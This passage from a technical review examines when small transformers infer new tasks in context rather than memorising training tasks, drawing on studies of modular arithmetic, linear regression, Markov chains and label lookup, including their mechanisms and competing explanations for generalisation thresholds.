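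To see how the spread and number of tasks interact, the same team trained another 480 models, four for each combination of the twelve caps with task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted a model as successful if its loss was below 1% of the worst possible value. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Models trained on enough tasks succeeded inside the cap, but only those with a wide cap also succeeded outside it.

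The boundary between success and failure runs diagonally across the map of results for the far side of the sphere, so the number of tasks a model needs depends on how widely they are spread. A threshold like 256 therefore can't apply in general. Models trained on few tasks from wide caps did badly even close to the pole, perhaps because the tasks were too thinly scattered.

With short sequences, the specialised models beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule without prior knowledge of the weights. They have learned that the tasks lie near the pole, which narrows the possibilities when examples are scarce. The best possible predictor for tasks from a cap would never infer a task outside it. A model that succeeds at the opposite pole is therefore not optimal for its own training data, so low training loss can't fully explain why it generalises.

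The threshold angle varies with the problem. Adding noise to the answers moved it to about 135°, as did replacing the numerical answers with yes-or-no ones. For a small nonlinear function it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues sampled the function's weights. Limiting the variety of inputs instead of tasks produced a noisier threshold, at about 105°. This resembles the modular result, which also depended on the fraction of inputs.

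Depth had no such effect, and models with two, three and ten layers all made the transition near 120°. In modular arithmetic, the results depend heavily on depth. This difference may come from the problems themselves because, as He and colleagues note, a single simplified attention layer can solve linear regression, but their modular tasks took at least two full layers.

Transformers may also remain unable to infer tasks in some held-out regions. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues (2025) in which regression transformers failed on tasks at right angles to the training tasks. They probably failed because such tasks depend on aspects of the input that never affected an answer during training. A cap doesn't create this problem, because even a narrow one contains tasks that give some weight to each of the ten input numbers.

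These results are for models at the end of training, after 58,000 steps. Goddard and colleagues left the question of when the general ability emerges to future work, but they found that specialisation happens in stages. With a 45° cap, a model at first used only the component of each input along the direction of the pole, and later used the rest as well.

The idea of spread needs care in modular arithmetic because the numbers start out as arbitrary symbols, so the task (5, 11) is no closer to (6, 11) than to (20, 11). Training can still leave gaps, since some values of a or b may not occur in any training task. If the rectangles fall at random, 32 tasks leave about 16 of the 29 values of a unused, 64 leave about 9, 128 leave about 3, and 256 usually leave none. Models begin to solve held-out tasks at about the number of training tasks where the last gaps disappear.

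Missing coefficient values probably aren't the main obstacle, though. With 128 training tasks, roughly three-quarters of the held-out tasks use only coefficients that occurred in training, and a model limited only by missing values should solve most of those. Yet in both grids, models start to solve held-out tasks at 256 training tasks.

A more direct test would confine the training tasks to a block of the grid. One could allow 20 values for each coefficient, train on 256 of the resulting 400 tasks, and test separately on the 144 remaining tasks inside the block and the 441 outside it. If the models solved only the 144 inside the block, they would have learned to recombine familiar coefficients but not to infer arbitrary ones.

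## What does the model compute before and after it can infer new tasks?

He et al. propose that the model at first picks a task it has stored, and later builds the answer from the examples by rescaling them and adding them together. The models' answers support this account fairly well, but the evidence about what happens inside the network is weaker.

### Matching the examples to a stored list

Suppose a model has stored 256 of the 841 tasks as pairs (a, b). It could then answer a query as follows:

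1. Take the first example and keep only the stored tasks that give the right z for its x and y.
2. Do the same with the next example, and go on until one task is left.
3. Compute ax + by for the query, using that task's a and b.

If the examples come from a stored task, about nine stored tasks fit the first example, and usually only the right one also fits the second. If they come from a held-out task, eight or nine stored tasks still fit the first example, all of them wrong, and usually none fits both. The network must still output an answer, and the best it can do with its stored tasks is to favour the one with the fewest mismatches. But even after 31 examples, that task typically agrees with only three or four of them, and its answer to the query is right about as often as a random guess.

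A real network probably weights tasks by how well they fit the examples instead of ruling them out one by one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this. Each known task has an internal task vector, and while examples are scarce, the network's state is a weighted average of these vectors. Such averages cover only part of the space of possible states, and the paper shows when a model has to leave that part to learn a task it hasn't stored.

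The idea that the modular models use a stored list is inferred from which queries they get right. He et al. don't show where in the weights the list is. More direct evidence comes from a different problem, where the tasks are random processes. When Gibson et al. copied a task vector from one sequence into the model's run on another, the predictions followed the copied task.

### Rescaling and adding examples

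Take the task (a, b) = (6, 6), which He and colleagues held out of training and used in many of their tests. Suppose the input contains (1, 2) with answer 18 and (3, 1) with answer 24, and the query is (5, 0). The query is minus the first example plus twice the second, so the same combination of the two answers gives the answer to the query:

−1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 1) = (5, 0)

−1 × 18 + 2 × 24 = 30 = 1 (mod 29)

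The rule itself gives 6 × 5 + 6 × 0 = 30, which is also 1 modulo 29, but the calculation never used the two sixes. The same method works for every task of this form because multiplying an input by c multiplies its answer by c, and adding two inputs adds their answers.

For any two examples and any query (x, y), the multipliers are

c₁ = (xy₂ − x₂y) / D and c₂ = (x₁y − xy₁) / D, where D = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

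Division is also modulo 29. For instance, 5 × 6 = 30 ≡ 1, so dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 6. The formula fails only when D is zero, which is when the two examples don't determine the task.

He and colleagues call the general method, which can combine any number of examples, Modular Regression. They also describe a simpler one, Ratio Matching, that rescales a single example. From (1, 2) with answer 18 it gets (3, 6) with answer 3 × 18 = 54, or 25 modulo 29. It needs an example with the same ratio y/x as the query, so it can answer far fewer queries. With randomly drawn inputs, and leaving out lucky guesses, the two methods can answer these shares of queries on a held-out task:

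| Examples | Ratio Matching | Modular Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 97% |
| 10 | 29% | nearly 100% |
| 31 | 65% | nearly 100% |

### Which queries the models get right

To find out which method their models use, He and colleagues fixed the examples and asked all 841 possible queries. After one example from the task (6, 6), both the two-layer and the four-layer model answer correctly only on multiples of that example. Ratio Matching predicts this pattern, but so does a stored list of tasks, because any stored task that fits the example also gives the right answer to every multiple of it and a wrong answer to every other query.

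With longer inputs of about ten examples, a stored list would still answer only about 3% of the queries on this held-out task correctly. The two-layer model still relies on rescaling, while the four-layer model answers nearly every query. Ratio Matching can answer only about 29% of queries from ten random examples, so the four-layer model must be using several examples at once.

However, the model seems to start combining examples only when it has more than the algebra requires, so whatever method it uses is less exact than the calculation above. After two examples, the vectors in its last layer are almost identical for every query except multiples of an example.

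Putting wrong labels in the context is another way to test this. A wrong label in either example spoils the two-example calculation. If 40% of the labels are wrong, two examples picked at random are both correct only 36% of the time. But in long sequences, the four-layer model still performs well with around 40% of the labels wrong, and a single wrong label makes no difference to it. He and colleagues suggest that the prediction is a weighted average over many examples.

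A vote among pairs of examples shows why pooling would help so much. The 31 examples form 465 pairs, each of which can yield an answer. If 19 labels are correct, 171 pairs contain no error, and nearly all of those yield the right answer. The answers from the other 294 pairs are spread over 29 numbers, about ten for each, so the right answer easily gets the most votes.

The two-layer model is much less robust, as expected from Ratio Matching. On average, a random query is a multiple of only about one of the 31 examples, so if that example's label is wrong, there is usually no other example to offset the error.

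However, robustness alone can't rule out a stored list. With 40% of the labels wrong, the correct stored task still fits about 19 of the 31 examples, far more than any other. The test is therefore most informative about the new algorithm when the task is held out. Qchohi and Rossi ran a version of it on both seen and held-out tasks, in which each label in the context had a chosen probability of being replaced by a random number. The accuracy of their six-layer models fell smoothly on both kinds of task as that probability rose.

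### Numbers arranged in circles

Both rescaling methods depend on multiplication modulo 29, and discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27 modulo 29, and its discrete logarithm is the exponent:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 27, modulo 29 | 1 | 27 | 4 | 21 | 16 | 26 | 6 |

Multiplying 4 by 16 means adding their exponents, 2 + 4 = 6, and looking up the number with exponent 6, which is also 6. (Multiplying directly gives 4 × 16 = 64, and 64 − 58 = 6.) The powers start repeating after 28 steps, so the exponents, or logarithms, fit on a circle with 28 positions, and multiplying by a nonzero number is a rotation. Zero has no logarithm, so it has no position on the circle.

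He and colleagues found this arrangement inside their models. Each layer has four attention heads, which run in parallel. In the two-layer model, one head in the first layer attends only to the current token and the two before it, so it mostly gathers numbers from within one example. The researchers kept the earlier examples fixed, fed in all 841 pairs (x, y), and plotted the head's outputs along the two directions in which the outputs varied most. The points formed small circles arranged around a larger circle, in the order of the discrete logarithms. The position on the larger circle depends on x, and zero is at the centre.

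This picture is the same for every task. A head in the second layer also attends to earlier examples, but its circles change with the task and the position in the sequence. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the head carries information about the task. That seems right in a weak sense, but any head that copies z values from earlier examples would also give different outputs for different tasks, so this variation isn't evidence that the head has worked out a and b.

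The models also show signs of representing the ratio y/x. In the third layer of the four-layer model and the first layer of the two-layer model, pairs with the same ratio produce similar vectors. On the circle, a ratio is a difference between two logarithms. For (1, 2), the logarithms are 0 and 15, so the difference is 15. For (3, 6), they are 19 and 6, so the difference is −13, which equals 15 modulo 28. A model that can compare these differences can find an example that is a multiple of the query.

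The circles form differently in the two-layer and four-layer models. In two-layer models, the vectors that represent the numbers before the first layer are already ordered by logarithm, with even and odd logarithms in separate groups. The four-layer model has no such order at that point, and the circles first appear in the output of an attention head. He et al. don't know why even and odd logarithms separate.

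In models trained on fewer tasks, the circles lose their shape and the attention patterns become patchy. These models also fail on held-out tasks, so the circles plausibly matter for inferring new tasks.

### What this evidence leaves open

Most of the evidence from inside the models is correlational. The circles are present in models that solve held-out tasks and degraded in models that don't, but the answers may not depend on the circles. Testing this would require disturbing the circles and checking whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. For example, rotating the representation of x by one position should make the model answer as if x had been multiplied by 27.

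The comparison also uses only finished models, so it can't show whether a single model replaces a stored list with rescaling during training. The six-layer runs with 256 tasks would be a good test, because the ability to infer new tasks appears in them and then fades. If the circles support this ability, they should form before or along with it. They might also decay when the ability fades, although they could survive if the stored list comes to dominate the output.

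The adding step is the least certain part. In an early version of the paper, He and colleagues report that they searched the network's feed-forward parts, which process each token's vector separately, for signals like those known from ordinary modular addition, but found nothing conclusive. In the final version, they rely instead on similarities between vectors. When the four-layer model has many examples, its last-layer vectors are similar for queries with the same answer, and the researchers treat this as a signature of Modular Regression. But the network's prediction comes directly from the last layer, so any accurate model would probably show this pattern, however it got the answer.

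It is also unclear whether the model ever identifies the task. On one reading, it only applies rules of thumb that turn examples into answers, and these work better with more examples. Ratio Matching fits this reading well, since it can answer some queries correctly after a single example, when 29 tasks are still possible. Modular Regression doesn't need a and b either, as the worked example shows.

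But the four-layer model might instead solve for a and b and then compute ax + by. Given enough correct examples, this produces exactly the same answers as combining the examples, so the grids of right and wrong answers can't distinguish the two methods. The order of the computation could, because a model can work out a and b before the query appears, whereas the multipliers c₁ and c₂ depend on the query. One could therefore look for a and b in the model's activations at the end of the last example. If they are there, changing them should change the answers to all later queries in a predictable way.

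In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on a simpler problem. The hidden task was to add a fixed number k, so the examples might be "5, 9" and "3, 7" for k = 4. They trained small two-layer transformers and averaged the output of the second layer's attention over many inputs with the same k to get a task vector for each k. These vectors lay almost perfectly on a straight line, in order of k. When they moved the model's internal state along that line, from the vector for the smallest k towards the one for the largest, the model usually added the intermediate number that matched the position on the line.

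So a small transformer can identify a task explicitly and use the result. This is evidence against explaining in-context learning in general by rules of thumb, but we can conclude little from it about the modular models. Those in the addition experiment trained on at most 16 values of k, few enough to store, so their task vectors are equally consistent with a stored list of tasks and a method for inferring new ones.

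### Interventions on related problems

Some later experiments do change the inside of a model that handles held-out tasks. Tianyu He and Darshil Doshi, from the modular arithmetic team, also worked on a study of pseudo-random number generators, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*. Each sequence follows the rule

next number = a × current number + c (mod m)

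and the model has to continue sequences whose a, c and m it never trained on. In a four-layer model, different attention heads group the numbers by their remainders after division by different small numbers. For a modulus divisible by 49, Tao and colleagues replaced the output of the head that grouped numbers by remainders modulo 14 with a constant. The model completely lost the part of the answer that depends on the factor 7, while its accuracy on the parts for 2 and 3 dropped but stayed above chance.

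Another head attends to the largest numbers so far, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus m. The researchers ran the model on a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never had this effect. So in this case the model does estimate part of the hidden task and use the estimate. Such an estimate is more useful in this problem because the model can't predict where the numbers wrap around without at least a rough value for m.

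Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found something closer to rules of thumb. Their sequences list products from small algebraic systems called groups, but the symbols change meaning between sequences, so the model can't memorize facts such as "kc = f". A four-layer model still reached near-perfect accuracy, including on eight-element groups it had not trained on.

Much of this success comes from a few rules that apply to many groups. If "ck = f" is in the context, the model copies f as the answer to "kc", which is right when order doesn't matter. When the query is x times y, the model also eliminates answers that the context already gives for x times something else, because multiplying x by different elements gives different results. On queries where copying was impossible, the rules that Todd and colleagues tested could account for an average of 84.7% of answers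 across context lengths, and the model got 87.3% right. They confirmed several of the rules by intervening. A single head did most of the copying, and it promoted a wrong answer when they put one in the context.

Todd and colleagues also tracked these skills during training, which the modular arithmetic study didn't do for its circuits. The model first learned which symbols belong to the same group, then how to copy answers, then how to eliminate wrong ones, and finally how to chain several facts to derive a new one. The finished model succeeded at chaining only about 60% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the other skills. In both problems, the model has the most trouble when it needs more than one fact, although chaining facts is a different operation from adding rescaled examples.

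The early solution in these runs is copying, without a stored list of tasks. The same is true of the pseudo-random sequences, where the model first learns to continue the ones that repeat within the context. Much later it learns the training sequences that don't repeat, and its accuracy on held-out moduli rises at the same time. The long delay is between easy and hard training sequences, with little or no further delay between the hard ones and held-out tasks. Copying can't explain the early success in the modular testbed, where at 60% of the inputs a query would repeat an earlier example in at most about 6% of sequences.

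## Do models generalise because memory runs out or because memorising is slow?

Transformers trained on modular arithmetic start to infer new tasks when their training set includes about 256 tasks. There are two main explanations for why the number of tasks matters. On the capacity account, the model can't store that many tasks, so it has to work them out from the examples. On the kinetic account, it could store them all, but storing more tasks takes longer, which gives the method for inferring tasks time to form first. Whichever solution forms first also reduces the error that the other needs to learn from.

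Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question for modular arithmetic. The best evidence comes from two other problems, and it favours slow memorising over limited memory as the explanation for the point at which models begin to generalise.

### How much there is to store

He and colleagues favour the capacity account, writing that the model "fails to store them all" as the number of tasks grows. But they varied model size only through depth, keeping the width at 512 numbers per token. Depth also changes how many steps of computation a model can do, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of storage.

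A rough count suggests that the models had plenty of space to memorise the training tasks. Each layer has about 3.1 million weights, so the two-layer model has about 6.3 million and the six-layer model about 19 million. With 256 tasks and 60% of the inputs, the training data contains 129,280 answers, so even the smaller model has about 49 weights per answer. The rules for all 256 tasks come to only 512 numbers. Usable capacity is smaller than the weight count, because weight decay keeps eroding what the model stores and training may not find an efficient way to store it, but 512 numbers are still very few for a network of this size.

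The six-layer runs with 256 tasks are more direct evidence. These models mostly go back to memorising by the end of training, so a lack of space can't be the reason they learned to infer tasks earlier in training. He and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of task inference in these runs to competition between two circuits (sets of connected parts that each carry out one computation).

The capacity account also doesn't explain the delay by itself. Perhaps the model fills its memory first and changes method when the memory is full. If so, accuracy on the training tasks should stall well short of perfect before the model starts to solve held-out tasks.

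### A race between memory and attention

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, developed the kinetic account on a much simpler problem. They created K items, each a random list of 63 numbers, and gave each item a fixed label, +1 or −1. An input contains 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them. The model can either recall the label from training or find the matching item in the input and read its label. They tested the second ability with items the model had never seen. To test recall, they ended the input with a familiar item but left out its labelled copy.

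A one-layer transformer memorised the labels when K was well below 10,000 and learned to look them up when K was well above it. Near 10,000, runs with different random starting weights did one or the other, with few in between.

The model in this problem memorises labels rather than tasks, and each memorised label is like a single stored answer in the modular testbed. The examples share no hidden rule to infer, so the general solution only has to copy a label from the context.

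To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a smaller model whose prediction is the sum of two scores. One score comes from a feed-forward network that sees only the final item, so it can memorise but can't look anything up. The other comes from an attention head that compares the final item with those in the input. Two numbers describe this head. The attention strength β determines how strongly it favours matching items, and the readout weight w determines how much the label it finds counts towards the prediction. With N labelled items in the input, the copy receives this share of the attention:

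e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

For N = 100, the share is 1% when β is 0, 60% when β is 5 and 99.6% when β is 10. Both β and w start near zero, and early in training they change at these rates:

dw/dt = (c₁/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) × w × e^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the network has memorised. Progress is slow at first because of the division by N. But a larger w makes β grow faster, and a larger β makes both grow faster, so a long period with almost no visible improvement ends in a sudden jump.

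Memorising slows this process by reducing c₁, which starts at about 0.5 because the feed-forward network's predictions start at chance. Once that network gives the right label a probability of 95%, c₁ is 0.05, and the attention head learns at a tenth of its original speed for the same β and w. The head has almost no effect on the feed-forward network until the jump, so the lookup ability does not slow memorising before then.

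If the feed-forward network memorised nothing, and w started at zero, the head would form after a time of about

N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the starting value of β. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 250 units of time. When the network does memorise, the head learns at a fraction 2c₁ of its full speed. It forms only if these fractions, added up over unlimited training, come to more than 250 units at full speed.

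The table shows what happens if the feed-forward network's error halves at regular intervals. The halving times are invented, but the rest follows from the theory.

| Time for the error to halve | Total learning time for the head, in full-speed units | When the head forms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | never |
| 170 | 245 | never |
| 175 | 252 | about 1,170 |
| 200 | 289 | about 580 |
| 400 | 577 | about 330 |

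A small change in the speed of memorising can therefore determine whether the head forms at all. When it does form, it usually forms fairly early, and long delays occur only close to the boundary between forming and not forming. In the third row, which is close to that boundary, the feed-forward network gives the right label an average probability of about 99.5% by the time the head forms, so that run would look a lot like delayed generalization.

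The starting weights matter too, because β₀ appears in an exponent. If β₀ were −0.1 instead of 0, the head would need about 276 units instead of 250, and the third row would change to "never". This explains why runs near the threshold fall into two groups. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 models on 9,666 items, and most either learned to look up labels early or still couldn't after about 450,000 steps.

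They also predicted how the threshold should depend on the input length, N. They trained feed-forward networks on their own to memorise K items, with K between 500 and 50,000, and measured the total learning time that each would leave for an attention head. This time grew roughly as K^0.7, so doubling the number of items gives the head about 60% more time. The time the head needs grows in proportion to N. Setting the two equal gives a threshold that grows as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43. They then trained full transformers with different values of N and measured an exponent of 1.41.

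Limited capacity does not easily explain this result. Doubling N raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, even though the number of items to memorise stays the same regardless of how many appear in each input.

Another experiment changed the threshold without changing what there was to memorise. In the original data, when an input has more +1 labels than −1 labels, its answer is slightly more likely to be +1, and this weak clue pushes w in the right direction. Nguyen and Reddy removed the clue by putting exactly 50 labels of each kind in every input. Many more runs then failed to learn the lookup, and the threshold rose considerably.

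Nguyen and Reddy's theory also covers networks limited by capacity. If a network can never memorise all the items, c₁ levels off above zero and the attention head eventually forms, however slowly. In the networks they measured, c₁ fell fast enough to keep the total learning time finite, so those networks weren't limited by capacity, though the two accept that others might be.

### Two thresholds in Markov chains

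Gibson and colleagues, including Reddy, applied the kinetic account to models that can store whole tasks. Each task is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With ten symbols, a chain is a ten-by-ten table of probabilities. The researchers drew T chains at random, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 256 symbols from those chains, and tested them on new chains.

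They found four strategies, depending on whether the model uses stored chains and whether it looks at single symbols or at pairs of neighbours:

| | Uses single symbols | Uses neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalises** | Predicts the symbols that are most common in the sequence | Predicts the symbols that have most often followed the current one |
| **Memorises** | Picks a stored chain by how common each symbol is | Picks a stored chain by how common each pair is |

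In the sequence A B A B A C A, a model that counts single symbols gives A the highest probability of coming next, because A makes up four of the seven symbols. A model that counts pairs gives B the highest probability, because B has followed A twice and C has followed it once. Counting pairs is the best possible strategy for a chain the model has never seen.

Models start by counting single symbols, whatever the number of chains. With few chains, they next learn to identify a stored chain by its single-symbol frequencies, then gradually use pairs more. With more chains, they switch abruptly from counting single symbols to counting pairs.

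Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each strategy by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. A model that counts pairs relies mainly on its two attention layers. The first records, at each position, which symbol came just before. The second finds the positions just after earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads the symbols there. Researchers call this two-step circuit an induction head.

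A model that memorises with pairs also first attends to the previous symbol. Its first feed-forward layer then encodes each pair, and its second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to make a task vector. The second feed-forward layer combines this vector with the current symbol to retrieve the stored probabilities. Tests with simple decoders suggest that the vector encodes which chain produced the sequence rather than the pair counts.

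Both single-symbol strategies average over the sequence in the first attention layer. The generalising one turns the average directly into a prediction, while the memorising one combines it with the current symbol to retrieve a stored chain.

The first threshold is at about 94 chains. Below it, the models memorise and never form an induction head. Above it, they do form one, in a time that hardly depends on T, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Runs close to the threshold again split into two groups.

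To find out what sets the head's timing, the researchers reduced the transformer to a version with only a few adjustable numbers. Two of them mattered most, one for attending to the previous symbol and one for matching symbols. Weak statistical patterns in the sequences push both in the right direction, slowly at first and then very fast. The reduced model predicts that the time the head takes to form grows roughly in proportion to N/(log N)², where N is now the length of the sequence. The prediction held for standard transformers trained with plain gradient descent, but not with more elaborate optimisers and position encodings.

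Two further experiments tested whether speed determines the first threshold. In one, the researchers slowed the learning of attention to the previous symbol tenfold, without changing what the network could compute, and trained ten times as long to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled. In the other, they sped up memorising by giving the second feed-forward part the identity of the chain each sequence came from. The threshold rose about tenfold.

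The slowed runs are the cleaner evidence because they changed only the relative speeds, not the network's capacity. Giving the network each chain's identity removed the need to infer it, which may have freed some capacity as well as time.

Above the first threshold, a model may still return to memorising, because stored chains give a lower loss on the training data. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the formation of the induction head until the training loss fell below the best that counting pairs can achieve. This time grows steeply with T, approximately as

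1 / (T₂ − T)²

where T₂, the second threshold, is about 7,000. Going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains halves the distance to T₂, so by this formula the general solution lasts about four times as long. Above T₂, it should last indefinitely.

The second threshold is less certain than the first because it comes from fitting a curve, and no finite run can prove that a model will never memorise. With more than about 256 chains, models memorised only some of them, and the share fell as T grew. Extending that trend to a share of zero gives a separate estimate of about 5,000 chains, which provides some support for the threshold.

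However, a model may keep a general solution for a very long time even if its memory isn't full. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that, with enough tasks, using stored tasks can give nearly the same predictions as the general method. Memorising then lowers the loss so little that the switch to it could take almost forever. This objection seems weaker for Markov chains, because Gibson and colleagues calculated that a perfect memoriser would keep a clear advantage across a broad range of T.

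To find out what limits storage, they built a simplified version of the memorising circuit and varied its parts. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made almost no difference. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the threshold about tenfold, and enlarging the task vector raised it steeply. The main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving the right probabilities once the network has identified the chain.

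Running out of memory is also much more plausible here than in modular arithmetic. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the transformer has only about 91,000 weights.

### What the accounts predict for modular arithmetic

The modular testbed might also have two thresholds. If so, the first is near 256 tasks, and the six-layer models trained on 256 tasks lie between the two, where the general solution is temporary. Models trained on 512 tasks would then either lie above the second threshold or need more than 200,000 steps to lose the general solution.

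The order of events is harder to explain, because it differs between experiments. In the Markov experiments, models above the first threshold generalise before they memorise the training chains, whereas the models trained on modular arithmetic do well on seen tasks first. Nguyen and Reddy's equations allow the general solution to arrive late only in a narrow range of conditions. If long delays are common in modular arithmetic, something other than the leftover error is probably causing the models to generalise. Weight decay is one candidate, because it keeps changing the weights when almost no error is left.

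The memorising and general solutions may also be less independent in modular arithmetic than in the label problem. In the label problem, a network can memorise without looking at the examples. The modular models need the examples for either solution, and both solutions may use the same parts of the network to read them. He et al. suggest that the model builds its general solution by combining tasks it has already learned. If so, faster memorising could help the general solution form instead of hindering it.

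A shortage of training data could also stop a model from memorising, but it probably doesn't explain the modular results. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied documents made of words drawn from random topics. They found that a model can specialise in its training topics only when the number of training tokens exceeds the number of probabilities that define those topics, while the data needed for the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics. In the modular experiments with 256 tasks, a single batch contains 128 triples from each task, and two are usually enough to determine the rule. An ideal learner that knew the form of the rules could therefore store all 256 tasks after one batch.

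The capacity and kinetic accounts make different predictions for several experiments:

| Experiment | Capacity account | Kinetic account |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the model at a fixed number of tasks | Wide enough models store all the tasks and stop inferring new ones | The result depends on which circuit speeds up more |
| Slow down only the circuit that infers tasks, and train for longer | The threshold stays where it is | The threshold rises |
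| Train many models near 256 tasks | Outcomes are similar across runs | Runs fall into two groups |

Varying the width is the easiest of these, but the result could be ambiguous. If wider models stop inferring new tasks, the reason may be that they have more room to store the old ones or just that they store them faster. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward layers in other in-context problems and found that wider models memorised more. They offer a third explanation, that training penalises complicated solutions less in larger models.

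A control experiment would help to separate limited capacity from slow memorisation. One could replace the 256 training tables with tables of random numbers, so that no rule connects the cells and the model can succeed only by storing answers. If a model learns the random tables almost perfectly, but one of the same width learns to infer new tasks when trained on the real tables, then a lack of capacity can't explain the generalisation, because a model of that width could have memorised the real tables too. Failure on the random tables would be less informative, because rules take far less space to store than unrelated answers.

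Slowing one circuit would be a more direct test of the kinetic account. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues knew which attention pattern the induction head needed and could slow only that. In the modular models, researchers haven't yet identified a part used only to infer new tasks. The circles that represent multiplication are probably a poor target, since a model that stores rules also has to multiply.

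Looking at individual runs would take far fewer resources. He et al. and Qchohi and Rossi both summarised several runs in a single number, which can't show whether runs near the threshold split into two groups. If two runs reach 99% on held-out tasks and a third stays at 3%, the average is 67%, which looks like three models that each learned part of the method.

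## Why do some models learn the general solution first and memorise later?

In the modular arithmetic experiments of He and colleagues, transformers do well on their training tasks before they can infer new ones. In several other problems, a model first learns a method that works on any task, then gradually specialises in its training tasks and gets worse at new ones. The best-studied case is linear regression, where even a rough version of the general method lowers the training loss. That may determine the order, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

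### Two ideal predictors

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setup that much later work uses. Each task is a list of eight weights, w, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. An input contains up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers, x, and an answer, y, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by w, plus noise. The training data use a fixed set of T tasks.

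This problem is convenient because the best possible predictor for the training tasks has an exact formula, and so does the best one for new tasks. The memorising predictor compares every training task with the examples and averages the tasks, giving task w the weight

exp(−(sum of squared errors of w on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples but shrinks the estimate towards zero to allow for noise:

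estimated w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, and I is the identity matrix. With a single weight, this simplifies to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose that tasks have one weight, the training tasks are −1 and +1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the input holds one example, x = 1 with y = 0.5. Task +1 misses the example by 0.5, so its weight is exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607. Task −1 misses by 1.5, so its weight is exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011. For the query x = 1, the memorising predictor therefore gives

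(0.607 − 0.011) / (0.607 + 0.011) = 0.96

while ridge regression gives 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40. If the example came from task +1, the memorising predictor is nearly right. If it came from a new task with a weight of 0.5, ridge regression is much closer.

### Models that move towards the general method and then away

The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor by the end of training. Those trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression, which improved their answers on new tasks but left their training loss higher than it needed to be. Further training made models more like the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like ridge regression if it was above. Weight decay lowered this threshold.

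A smaller, four-layer transformer, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, shows the order of learning. Below the threshold, the gap between the model's predictions and those of ridge regression shrank early in training, then grew as the model started to memorise. The time at which the gap was smallest grew roughly as T^0.47, where T is the number of tasks, so quadrupling T nearly doubled that time. Above the threshold, the gap was still shrinking after two million steps.

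The minimum shows when a model comes closest to ridge regression, but the model may still be far from it at that point. A model trained on very few tasks might move toward ridge regression for a while without ever getting good at new tasks.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer rise and fall of in-context learning in a problem with no hidden rule to infer. Each input contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either recall the right label or copy it from a matching image.

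To test copying, Singh and colleagues took characters from two classes and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1. Accuracy rose well above chance (50%), then fell back as training continued, while the training loss kept falling. The decline is surprising because copying was enough to solve every training example. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million. Using more classes slowed the decline, but making the network deeper had no consistent effect.

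Singh and colleagues described learning the general solution first and memorising later as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. Penalising large weights seemed to stop in-context learning from fading, and recall of the stored labels faded instead.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) explain the rise and fall in regression without invoking competing circuits or limited memory. They replaced the transformer with a kernel machine, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Unlike a neural network, it can't learn new features of the data, but mathematicians can calculate which parts of a function it will learn from little data and which need more.

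With the kernels that Turnbull and Simon studied, the machine learns simple products of the input numbers first. In the regression problem, this leads to three stages:

1. It predicts from the average of the training tasks and ignores the examples.
2. It multiplies each example's answer by its input and adds up the results, which is approximately ridge regression.
3. It learns products of more and more numbers, which pull its estimate towards the nearest training task.

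The second stage is only approximate. With L examples and d weights, the estimate recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true task if the training tasks average to zero, or 64% for 16 examples and eight weights.

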